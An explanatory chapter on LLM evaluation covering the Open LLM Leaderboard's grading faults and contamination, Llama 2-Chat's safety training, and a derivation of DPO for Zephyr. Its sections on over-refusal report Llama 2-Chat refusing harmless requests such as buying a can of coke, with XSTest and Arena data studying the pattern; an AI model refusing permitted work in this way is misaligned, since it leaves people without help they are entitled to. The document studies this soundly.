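Hugging Face's RLHF team started the leaderboard after trying to compare several published models and finding it nearly impossible, according to the company's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*. Developers reported scores without code that anyone could rerun, and usually chose the prompts and settings that suited their model best. Lambert, who was involved early on, recalls in Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* that the board began as an internal tool. To make scores comparable, the team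 tested every model on the same questions, in the same order and with the same code, on Hugging Face's own computers.

Anyone could submit an open-weight model that ran on a stable version of Transformers, a widely used software library. Hugging Face left out closed models because their developers can change them without notice and because it could not run them on its own cluster, according to the leaderboard's FAQ. The leaderboard drew more than two million visitors in ten months.

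### Six tests and one average

Version 1 ranked models by the plain average of six scores. The last column shows how many solved examples came before each question.

| Test | Task | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answer grade-school science questions | 25 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible next step in a situation | 10 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects, including math, history and law | 5 |
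| TruthfulQA | Avoid falsehoods that are common online | 0 (in practice 6) |
| Winogrande | Choose which of two words fills a blank | 5 |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school math word problems | 5 |

The leaderboard started with ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. In autumn 2023 the team added WinoGrande, GSM8K and a reading test called DROP, and reran more than 2,000 models. Clémentine Fourrier (2023) reported in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* that the ranking of base models hardly changed, while many fine-tuned models with 13 billion parameters or more changed places.

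Only TruthfulQA came near a safety property. OpenAI had used the same questions to test InstructGPT, but the leaderboard used a multiple-choice version. Each question comes with a set $T$ of true answers and a set $F$ of false ones, and the score is the share of the model's probability that falls on the true ones:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{a \in T} P(a)}{\sum_{a \in T} P(a) + \sum_{a \in F} P(a)}$$

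If a model gives the true answers a combined probability of 0.03 and the false ones 0.01, it scores 0.75 on that question. The model never writes an answer. A model can score well and still make up facts when a user asks about something else. The test also doesn't check whether a model will help someone do harm.

### One model, three MMLU scores

While the board still had four tests, users noticed that LLaMA's MMLU score was far below the one in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the grading code. People were using three different programs to run MMLU. The programs used the same questions and almost the same prompts, but decided in different ways whether a model had answered correctly.

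The original code, from MMLU's creators at Berkeley, compares only the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and awards the point if the right letter has the highest. Stanford's HELM scores what the model would write, so a model whose most likely next word is "Zygote" gets no point, even if it gives the right letter a higher probability than the other three. The leaderboard used the Evaluation Harness, from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, which at the time compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

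| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by about eight points with the original code and lost to it by four with the Harness. Falcon-7B did no better than guessing with the original code but scored slightly higher than LLaMA-7B with the Harness. EleutherAI's contributors changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. This made the leaderboard's scores consistent with one another, though not comparable with every MMLU score in developers' announcements.

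The leaderboard included the DROP test for only a few weeks. Its questions require a model to read a passage and then count, sort or do arithmetic, and most models scored below 10 out of 100. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* describes two main faults. The code cut off answers at the first full stop, so 12.25 became 12, and no model got any decimal answer right. The code also did not recognize a correct answer of 10 as a number if the model started a new line after it. This affected better models more, because they copied the layout of the solved examples and went on to write another passage. Fixing the test properly would have meant rerunning more than half of the examples, so the team removed it.

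The evaluation code for GSM8K had a similar fault. It treated a colon as the end of an answer, which penalized wordy models, and several models from the Chinese company 01.AI scored zero.

### Contamination and merging

Preference data was one source of contamination. In *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum, users pointed out that two public preference datasets contained TruthfulQA prompts. Many of the top 7-billion-parameter models had been trained on one of these datasets or built from a model that had. A Hugging Face engineer ran a detection tool on the models users had listed and confirmed contamination on at least TruthfulQA.

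Merging spread the problem. A *merge* combines the weights of two or more models with the same architecture, for instance by averaging the corresponding numbers. It needs no training data and very little computation, and free software had made it easy. One developer trained a model called LeoScorpius on Nectar, one of the two datasets. Another merged LeoScorpius into trinity-v1, a third built go-bruins-v2.1.1 from trinity-v1, and a fourth merged go-bruins into another model. The later developers may never have seen a TruthfulQA question, but their models inherited the advantage. People picked the highest-ranked models to merge, so the leaderboard helped spread contaminated weights.

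A later report on the forum, *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, found that every 7-billion-parameter model ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. Many entries were also near copies of one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a study that started with the 3,862 models listed in March 2024 and had 591 left after removing redundant ones.

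Scores were much easier to raise on some tests than on others. In *Brainstorming*, a thread xxyyy123 opened to complain about merged models at the top, another user compared the base model Mistral-7B with the best score any fine-tuned version of it had reached on each test. The gains were 35.3 points on GSM8K, 30.6 on TruthfulQA and 13.1 on ARC, but only 1.1 on MMLU. TruthfulQA, the only test with a bearing on safety, was therefore among the easiest ways to raise a model's overall score. Because that score averages six tests, a gain of 30.6 points on TruthfulQA alone adds 5.1 points to it.

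Not all of these gains came from contamination. As xxyyy123 argued, practice on other math problems can teach a real skill, whereas training on test questions with the numbers changed mostly inflates the score. Two users wrote that go-bruins-v2.1.1 was the best small model they had tried for role-play and dialogue. Hugging Face's staff agreed that a contaminated model could still be good, but its score no longer measured how good it was.

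The team flagged contaminated models and hid them by default, but it could not check every model on the leaderboard. The detection tool needed probabilities that the team had not saved and an uncontaminated ancestor of each model for comparison. That ancestor was hard to identify when developers did not say which models they had merged.

### Version 2

By 2024 the best models also had little room left to improve their scores. The highest scores in Hugging Face's table of version 1 results were 92.8 on HellaSwag, where people get about 95, 91.5 on Winogrande, and 89.4 on MMLU. Some of these scores may come from contaminated models. MMLU contained wrong answer keys and unanswerable questions, so a perfect score was not a sensible goal. When many models are within a few points of the ceiling, such faults can decide which one ranks first.

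In June 2024 Hugging Face archived version 1 of the leaderboard and replaced all six tests, as it announced in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

| Test | Task |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder, expert-reviewed exam questions with ten choices instead of four |
| GPQA | Answer PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
| MuSR | Solve puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries |
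| MATH Level 5 | Solve the hardest problems from a set of high-school competitions |
| IFEval | Obey instructions that a program can check, such as using no capital letters |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Complete 23 varied tasks, from logic to detecting sarcasm |

The team also changed how it averaged the scores. Version 1 used raw percentages, so a model that guessed at random got about 50 on Winogrande, which has two choices, and 0 on GSM8K, where it had to produce a number. Version 2 set random guessing to zero on every test. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the formula, which with scores in percent is:

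$$\text{rescaled score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{guessing score}}{100 - \text{guessing score}}$$

Any score below the guessing level becomes zero. On a test with four choices, guessing gets 25%, so a raw 40% becomes 100 × (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20. On MMLU-Pro, with ten choices, guessing gets 10%, so the same raw 40% becomes 33.

The formula can reverse a ranking. In an example from the launch announcement, model A scores 0 on a test where it must write its own answer and 52 on a test with two choices, while model B scores 10 and 40. A's raw average is higher, at 26 against 25, but both models are close to guessing on the two-choice test. The formula turns A's 52 into 4 and B's 40 into 0, so B now leads by 5 to 2 because it did better on the written-answer test.

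After the tests and scoring method changed, some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first with 43.02, and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct second with 36.67. Both had been in the old top ten, as had models from 01.AI, Cohere and Abacus AI. A large drop does not prove that a model had memorized the old tests, because a model that was weak at competition math would also be expected to fall.

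The new scores suggested that instruction tuning could make models worse at some tasks. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA and its base model scored 19.67, which correspond to about 29% and 40% of questions correct before rescaling. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive fine-tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. The team also noticed that chat models sometimes did considerably worse on MATH than their base models, and suggested that chat training had made them too wordy. Both observations resemble the "alignment tax" that OpenAI found with InstructGPT.

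On MATH, at least part of the tax came from grading errors. The grading code required every solution to end with a fixed sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes asked why that model scored lower than its own base version. Hugging Face's staff replied that instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models did not follow the format of the solved examples. Many models put the answer in a box, where the code could not find it. The code also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers.

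Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the team regraded all 3,751 models in February 2025 with a better program. Models gained an average of 61 correct answers out of 1,324. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled. The top four models on the overall board kept their places, but some others rose 200 places or more. For the previous eight months, the board had ranked many models partly on whether they ended their answers with the required sentence.

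### Why it closed

Kearns reports that the leaderboard stopped taking submissions on March 13, 2025, with 4,576 models on version 2. The team said it stopped because its tests were becoming obsolete as developers turned to reasoning models and to agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The team had evaluated more than 11,000 models across both versions, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page.

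No other leaderboard took over its role. The day after the closure, burtenshaw posted a list of alternative leaderboards, with Chatbot Arena first, and welcomed the end of relying on one company to evaluate everything. One reply objected that independent developers had lost the only place where they could compare their models with those of big companies. The complaint was fair, because Hugging Face had tested models by unknown hobbyists, while Arena needs thousands of votes to rank a model.

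In February 2026 the company introduced a decentralized system. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) explains that each test can now have its own leaderboard, which collects scores from the models' pages. Anyone can propose a result, and a badge marks those that someone can reproduce. The company noted that the best models now scored above 91% on MMLU and 94% on GSM8K, yet some models with high scores on such tests still could not reliably browse the web or write production code. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the new system keeps a history of submissions. But Hugging Face no longer reruns every model centrally, as it did for the old board to deal with developers' self-reported scores. For a single overall number, people now use composite indexes from independent testers.

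### What test scores can show about an assistant

Test scores can show what a model knows if the grading works and the questions have not leaked. But the leaderboard's average covered fewer separate abilities than its six tests might suggest. In the study of 591 models that Kearns describes, a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, and model size explained about a quarter of the variation in that factor. A high rank therefore often meant that a model was good at tests in general, partly because it was large.

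Of the leaderboard's tests, IFEval came closest to measuring how well a model follows instructions, which is the aim of the InstructGPT recipe. But it covers only instructions that a program can check, so if a prompt asks for exactly three sections and no capital letters, a useless answer that meets both requirements passes.

Test scores don't directly measure whether people like a model's answers, although the two often go together. Hugging Face noted that scores on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard correlated well with Chatbot Arena's ranking. This is unsurprising across a wide range of models, since strong models tend to do better at everything, but the correlation is less useful for choosing between two good models. A user in the *Brainstorming* thread gave the example of Yi-34B, which did better than Mixtral 8x7B on MMLU but worse in Arena's votes. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*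 recommended the Open LLM Leaderboard for finding the best base model and Arena for finding the best chat model. Even so, the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked assistants too in practice, since seven of the first ten models on version 2 had "Instruct" or "Chat" in their names.

The scoring also favored guessing over abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that version 2's tests generally gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of the questions on a four-choice test. If it answered "I don't know" to the rest, its score of 80% would rescale to 73. If it guessed, it would get another 5% right on average, and its rescaled score would be 80. Rescaling removed the advantage of guessing only for a model that guessed on every question.

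Neither version of the leaderboard included harmful requests. If a developer trained a model to explain how to make a weapon to anyone who asked, its rank would not change as long as its knowledge stayed intact. The team dropped TruthfulQA from version 2, partly because it had leaked into so much training data, and did not replace it with another test of truthfulness. Checking whether a model refuses what it should requires sending it harmful requests and reading the replies, which separate safety test suites do.

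## Llama 2-Chat, the full recipe with public weights

Meta sent about 2,000 requests of this kind to Llama 2-Chat, the assistant it released in July 2023. Unlike Alpaca and Vicuna, Llama 2-Chat went through all three stages of the InstructGPT recipe, and Meta added safety as a separate training goal. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the process in detail. Meta released versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and allowed commercial use, which it had not done with the first LLaMA. It held back a 34-billion-parameter version because there had not been time to test that model thoroughly for harmful behavior.

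### Written answers and comparisons

Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data, but much of it was repetitive or poor. Results improved when the team set aside millions of those examples and used far fewer, written by paid annotators. It stopped collecting these at 27,540. In a check of 180 examples, the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so Meta shifted more of its effort to collecting human comparisons of model answers. Touvron and colleagues argue that people can judge writing that is better than what they could produce themselves, much as they can appreciate art without being artists.

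For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, chose the better answer and marked how much better it was, from "significantly" down to "negligibly". Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings amount to between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, so Meta's dataset was larger, but by less than the raw counts suggest.

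The weekly schedule kept the reward models up to date. Each round of training changes how the model answers, so Meta collected comparisons of the model's latest answers before starting the next round.

| | InstructGPT | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 12,725 | 27,540 |
| Preference data | Rankings of four to nine answers | Choices between two answers, with a grade for how much better |
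| Prompts for the comparisons | Mostly from customers | Written by annotators |
| Reward models | One, with 6 billion parameters | Two, each starting from a version of the chat model |
| Training on the reward | PPO | Picking the best of several answers, then PPO |
| Priority during training | Helpfulness | Helpfulness and safety, with separate data for each |

### Two reward models and a rule for combining them

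Helpfulness and safety can conflict. For example, Touvron and colleagues report that a full explanation of how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. A single reward model would have to learn both which answer is better and whether the prompt is an attempt to cause harm, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each goal.

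Both reward models used InstructGPT's loss with an added margin that pushed the two scores further apart when the annotator had a strong preference. The margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy only from 62.5% to about 63%. The safety model's loss also had a term that taught it to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, which raised its accuracy by a little under one point. The final models predicted 63.2% of the annotators' helpfulness choices and 64.5% of their safety choices. They did much better on pairs where the annotators marked one answer as significantly better (80.7% and 94.3%), but their accuracy was close to chance on pairs the annotators could hardly separate.

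During reinforcement learning, a rule decided which score counted. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, with safety score $R_s$ and helpfulness score $R_h$:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta put the tag on prompts that might draw out an unsafe answer. If the Ponzi prompt had the tag, the explanation would score 0.21. Without the tag it would score 0.98, because 0.21 is above the threshold of 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe answers, so the tags mattered. Meta then rescaled the resulting score and subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model, as OpenAI had done.

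The rule ignores helpfulness on a tagged prompt. If a harmless question gets the tag because it mentions a bomb, refusing it doesn't lower the model's reward. This may be one source of the over-refusal that outside researchers soon found.

### Picking the best answer, then PPO

Meta trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For the earlier ones, it used *rejection sampling*. The 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model on the highest-scoring answer as if a person had written it. Meta also fine-tuned the smaller models on these answers, so they were partly distilled from the large one. Meta added PPO only after the fourth version, starting from the model that rejection sampling had produced.

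The third version of Llama 2-Chat got worse at writing poems that rhyme. Meta had trained it only on answers from the previous version, and fixed the problem by adding the best answers from all earlier versions. OpenAI had dealt with a similar loss of abilities in InstructGPT by mixing pretraining text into the training.

Meta also used a shortcut for safety training called *context distillation*. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a harmful request, collected the more careful answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. On harmless prompts, this made answers worse and caused more needless refusals, so Meta used the method only on prompts written to provoke harmful answers. It kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original answer.

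### What Meta's raters found

Meta compared the helpfulness of its models with that of others on more than 4,000 prompts, including single questions and longer conversations. Three raters judged each pair of answers on a seven-point scale. Against gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, the largest Llama 2-Chat model won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The 34-billion-parameter version won more than 75% of its comparisons with Vicuna-33B and Falcon-40B, open-weight models of about the same size.

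The near-tie with ChatGPT depended on the *system prompt*, a paragraph of instructions placed before the user's message. Meta had given both models the same one, which asked for helpful, respectful and safe answers. When Meta repeated the test without a system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose to 44%, an increase larger than the original gap between the models. Meta also noticed that on factual questions where both answers were correct, raters sometimes preferred Llama 2-Chat's for its style.

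The Llama 2 paper lists other limits of the comparison: the prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, raters judged only the last answer in a conversation, and different prompts or instructions might have changed the outcome. Raters also agreed with one another least when two models performed similarly, as these two did.

The safety evaluation used 1,351 single prompts and 623 conversations designed to provoke harmful answers. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than that of every rival. ChatGPT and Falcon came next, followed by MPT (an open-weight model from MosaicML) and Vicuna. Falcon did well partly because its answers were only a sentence or two long. Many of them were safe but of little use, so its average rating was 3.88, against 4.45 for the 34-billion-parameter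 Llama 2-Chat. Touvron and colleagues warn that the standards behind these ratings probably favor their own model.

Fine-tuning also raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on TruthfulQA from 50% to 64%, still well below ChatGPT's 78%. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful language, the share of toxic outputs fell from 24.6% to 0.01%.

### Refusing harmless requests

Meta tested whether safety training made the model less helpful. The team kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and increased the safety examples from none to about 100,000. The average safety score rose, and the average helpfulness score stayed level. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in the helpfulness test. But it refused far more often on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Touvron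 and colleagues concede that in some cases "our safety tuning goes too far".

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a public test for over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The researchers read every response themselves and marked it as an answer, a full refusal or a mix of the two (a partial refusal). The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

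| Model | Safe prompts: full refusal | Safe prompts: partial refusal | Unsafe prompts: full refusal | Unsafe prompts: partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, original system prompt | 38 | 21.6 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, no system prompt | 14 | 15.6 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.8 | 0.8 | 23.5 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, safety system prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 87.5 | 9 |
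| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2 | 97.5 | 2 |

When someone asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2-Chat replied that the question contained a harmful and illegal request. It fully refused 24 of 25 questions about violent-sounding acts in safe settings such as video games. Röttger and colleagues think the model learned to react to individual words, perhaps because "killing" rarely appeared in a harmless sense in its safety training. They could not check this because Meta published the weights but not the details of the training data.

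Some of Llama 2-Chat's refusals added almost no safety, at least on these prompts. Meta stopped recommending the original system prompt after an early draft of the XSTest paper and other criticism. Without it, full refusals of safe prompts fell by 24 percentage points, and the model still did not fully comply with any of the 200 unsafe ones. GPT-4 refused fewer safe prompts than Llama 2-Chat did with or without the system prompt, and complied with only one unsafe prompt. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered nearly all the safe prompts but also most of the unsafe ones, including requests for drug recipes and instructions for self-harm.

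The researchers wrote the prompts to mislead models, so the 38% is not Llama 2-Chat's refusal rate on everyday requests. Meta's 0.05% is closer to ordinary use, though Meta measured it with its own prompts and an automatic detector. Röttger and colleagues consider some over-refusal reasonable if it makes a model significantly safer. For example, refusing violent questions set in fiction closes off an easy way to disguise a harmful request.

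### How Arena voters treated refusals

Llama 2-Chat did worse on Chatbot Arena than Meta's evaluation would suggest. A copy of the Arena table from November 8, 2023, *leaderboard table 20231108* (2023), lists the 70-billion-parameter version at 1072 points, below GPT-3.5-turbo at 1109, Vicuna-33B at 1095, and WizardLM-70B, which other developers had built on Llama 2, at 1096. Meta's raters had strongly preferred even the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat to Vicuna-33B, yet the Arena scores imply that Vicuna would win about 53% of votes against the 70-billion-parameter version.

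Röttger and colleagues report that by December 14, Llama 2-Chat ranked 19th on Arena but fourth on AlpacaEval, which uses a model to choose between answers. The Arena rank slightly understates Llama 2-Chat's standing because Chiang and colleagues had begun to list different versions of closed models such as GPT-4 separately.

Refusals could explain part of the difference between the two boards. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that model judges rate refusals on ethical grounds significantly more favorably than people do, but found no such gap for refusals on technical grounds.

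A companion study, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), analyzed how people voted in 49,938 Arena battles in which the voter had asked a single question. It distinguishes *ethical refusals*, in which the model declines because a request seems harmful or inappropriate, from *technical refusals*, in which the model lacks the information or ability to answer, for instance to look up today's gold price. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted answers with 88% accuracy and also identified those that came with an ethical warning.

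| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1.2% | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 39% | 46% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 41% | 51% |

When the rival model gave a normal answer, a model that refused on ethical grounds won only 4% of the time, and one that refused because it was technically unable to help won 13%. After Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and for the length of their answers, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning the vote by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

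These figures give a rough estimate of how much refusals could have lowered Llama 2-Chat's rating. If a tie counts as half a win, a normal answer earns about 0.52 of a vote and an ethical refusal about 0.29, a loss of 0.23. The 24-point gap between Llama 2-Chat and WizardLM corresponds to 3.4 more wins per hundred votes for WizardLM. Refusals alone would explain the gap if Llama 2-Chat refused about 15 more prompts per hundred than WizardLM did, or about 10 more using Pasch's adjusted figures. That is possible for such a cautious model, but it is a large difference. Arena voters also ask about code and reasoning, which Meta's evaluation left out, so weaker answers probably account for some of the gap.

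### Needed caution or needless refusal?

One can see the penalty as a fault of the leaderboard, because someone who types a harmful request usually wants an answer and will vote for the model that gives one. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. Ethical refusals won only 11% of the time even when the tool flagged the prompt. If developers train for votes like these, they will make models less safe.

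But the tool had not flagged 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. Many were jokes or questions about cheating in video games, and models that refused them won just 7% of votes. On this evidence, voters were mostly penalizing the fault that XSTest measures, and a leaderboard should lower a model's rank for it. The tool can miss harmful requests, though, so some unflagged prompts may have been harmful.

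To test whether justified refusals lowered Llama 2-Chat's Arena rank, researchers would need to count its refusals there, have people who had not seen the votes judge whether each was needed, and recompute the ranking without the needed ones. A large rise would show that voters had penalized the model for proper caution, while little change would mean that needless refusals or weak answers caused its rank.

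A vote against a refusal is weak evidence that the model should have answered. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, compared with 0.04% for whether the user's intent was harmless. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found in an experiment that people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals.

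Other researchers have tried to separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of the prompt. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, modeled Arena users' taste for risky prompts alongside their choice between answers. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared how often users continued the conversation when a model refused a prompt and when it answered a nearly identical one. For Koala-13B, an early open-weight model, this shrank the apparent drop in continuation after a refusal from 21 percentage points to 3, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. Refusals clearly drove users away in seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group that he could measure precisely.

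Kireyev points out that Pasch made no such adjustment. This objection is weaker for Arena votes, because both answers respond to the same prompt. Kireyev's method also could not give a precise result for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. The model refused 68% of the risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that it had answered too few prompts similar to the ones it refused.

### The wording of refusals and newer tests

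The wording of a refusal also affects how people receive it. On XSTest, Llama 2-Chat often refused at length, while nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals were one stock sentence. Among the ethical refusals Pasch studied, longer ones and those that addressed the user's request did better. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were rare, though they were still slightly less satisfied overall than people who received no refusals.

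XSTest is less useful now. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated for the recent models it examined. Over-refusal still appears on a harder test, OR-Bench-Hard, where Claude Opus 5, a closed model from Anthropic, failed to answer 23.6% of the prompts. In about three quarters of those cases, a separate filter had stopped the request. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets no such filter unless they add one, so the model's refusals depend on its training and the system prompt they choose.

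## Zephyr and AlpacaEval, where models supply the preferences

Meta could pay for more than a million human comparisons and for the engineering that PPO requires, but most developers of open-weight models could afford neither. In October 2023, three months after Llama 2-Chat came out, a team at Hugging Face described Zephyr-7B, which has a tenth as many parameters as the largest Llama 2-Chat but scored higher on MT-Bench. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) collected no human comparisons. They had GPT-4 score the candidate answers, and they used direct preference optimization (DPO) in place of both the reward model and PPO.

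### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same penalized objective that PPO maximizes. Without InstructGPT's extra term for pretraining text, the objective for a single prompt $x$ is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen SFT model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting. Since $r$ equals $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

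$$-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that its values add up to some number $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ instead of to 1. Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

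In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes:

$$-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right]+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Training cannot change the last term, because $Z(x)$ depends only on the reward and the SFT model. The average in the first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$.

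So the ideal result of RLHF is the SFT model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Suppose the SFT model gives each of two answers half the time, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the ideal model gives the better answer 73% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, a much weaker penalty, it gives the better answer more than 99.99% of the time.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

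$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, what remains of each answer's reward is a score:

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

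Making the recorded preferences as probable as possible then gives the DPO loss:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is InstructGPT's reward-model loss with a different score. An answer's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began, so the language model serves as its own reward model.

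Before training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same and every pair has a loss of 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls to 0.49 if the preferred answer becomes ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely. It also falls to 0.49 if the preferred answer becomes ten times *less* likely and the rejected one a thousand times less likely. The loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's likelihood changes relative to the rejected one's, and this turned out to matter for Zephyr.

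### What it saves and what it gives up

Each DPO training step only computes how probable two stored answers are under two models, so the model in training doesn't have to generate any answers. Tunstall and colleagues report that their training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

The drawback is that DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO keeps generating new answers and can use prompts that nobody has ranked answers to. A team can run DPO in rounds and collect new comparisons for each, as Meta did every week, but this reduces the savings. The derivation also shows only that the two methods have the same ideal solution, and a real network trained on a limited number of pairs may not reach it.

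Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one experiment, people preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4, judging the same comparisons, chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when prompted to pick the one that better covered the important points, and 54% of the time when the prompt also mentioned conciseness. The researchers had added the second prompt because GPT-4 tended to choose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. They left open how over-optimization of the reward would appear in DPO, which has no explicit reward model.

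### How Hugging Face trained Zephyr

Zephyr started from Mistral-7B, an open-weight base model from the French company Mistral AI. The team did supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5-turbo. The first fine-tuned model made capitalization mistakes and prefaced its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization in the data, filtered out unwanted replies and kept about 200,000 conversations.

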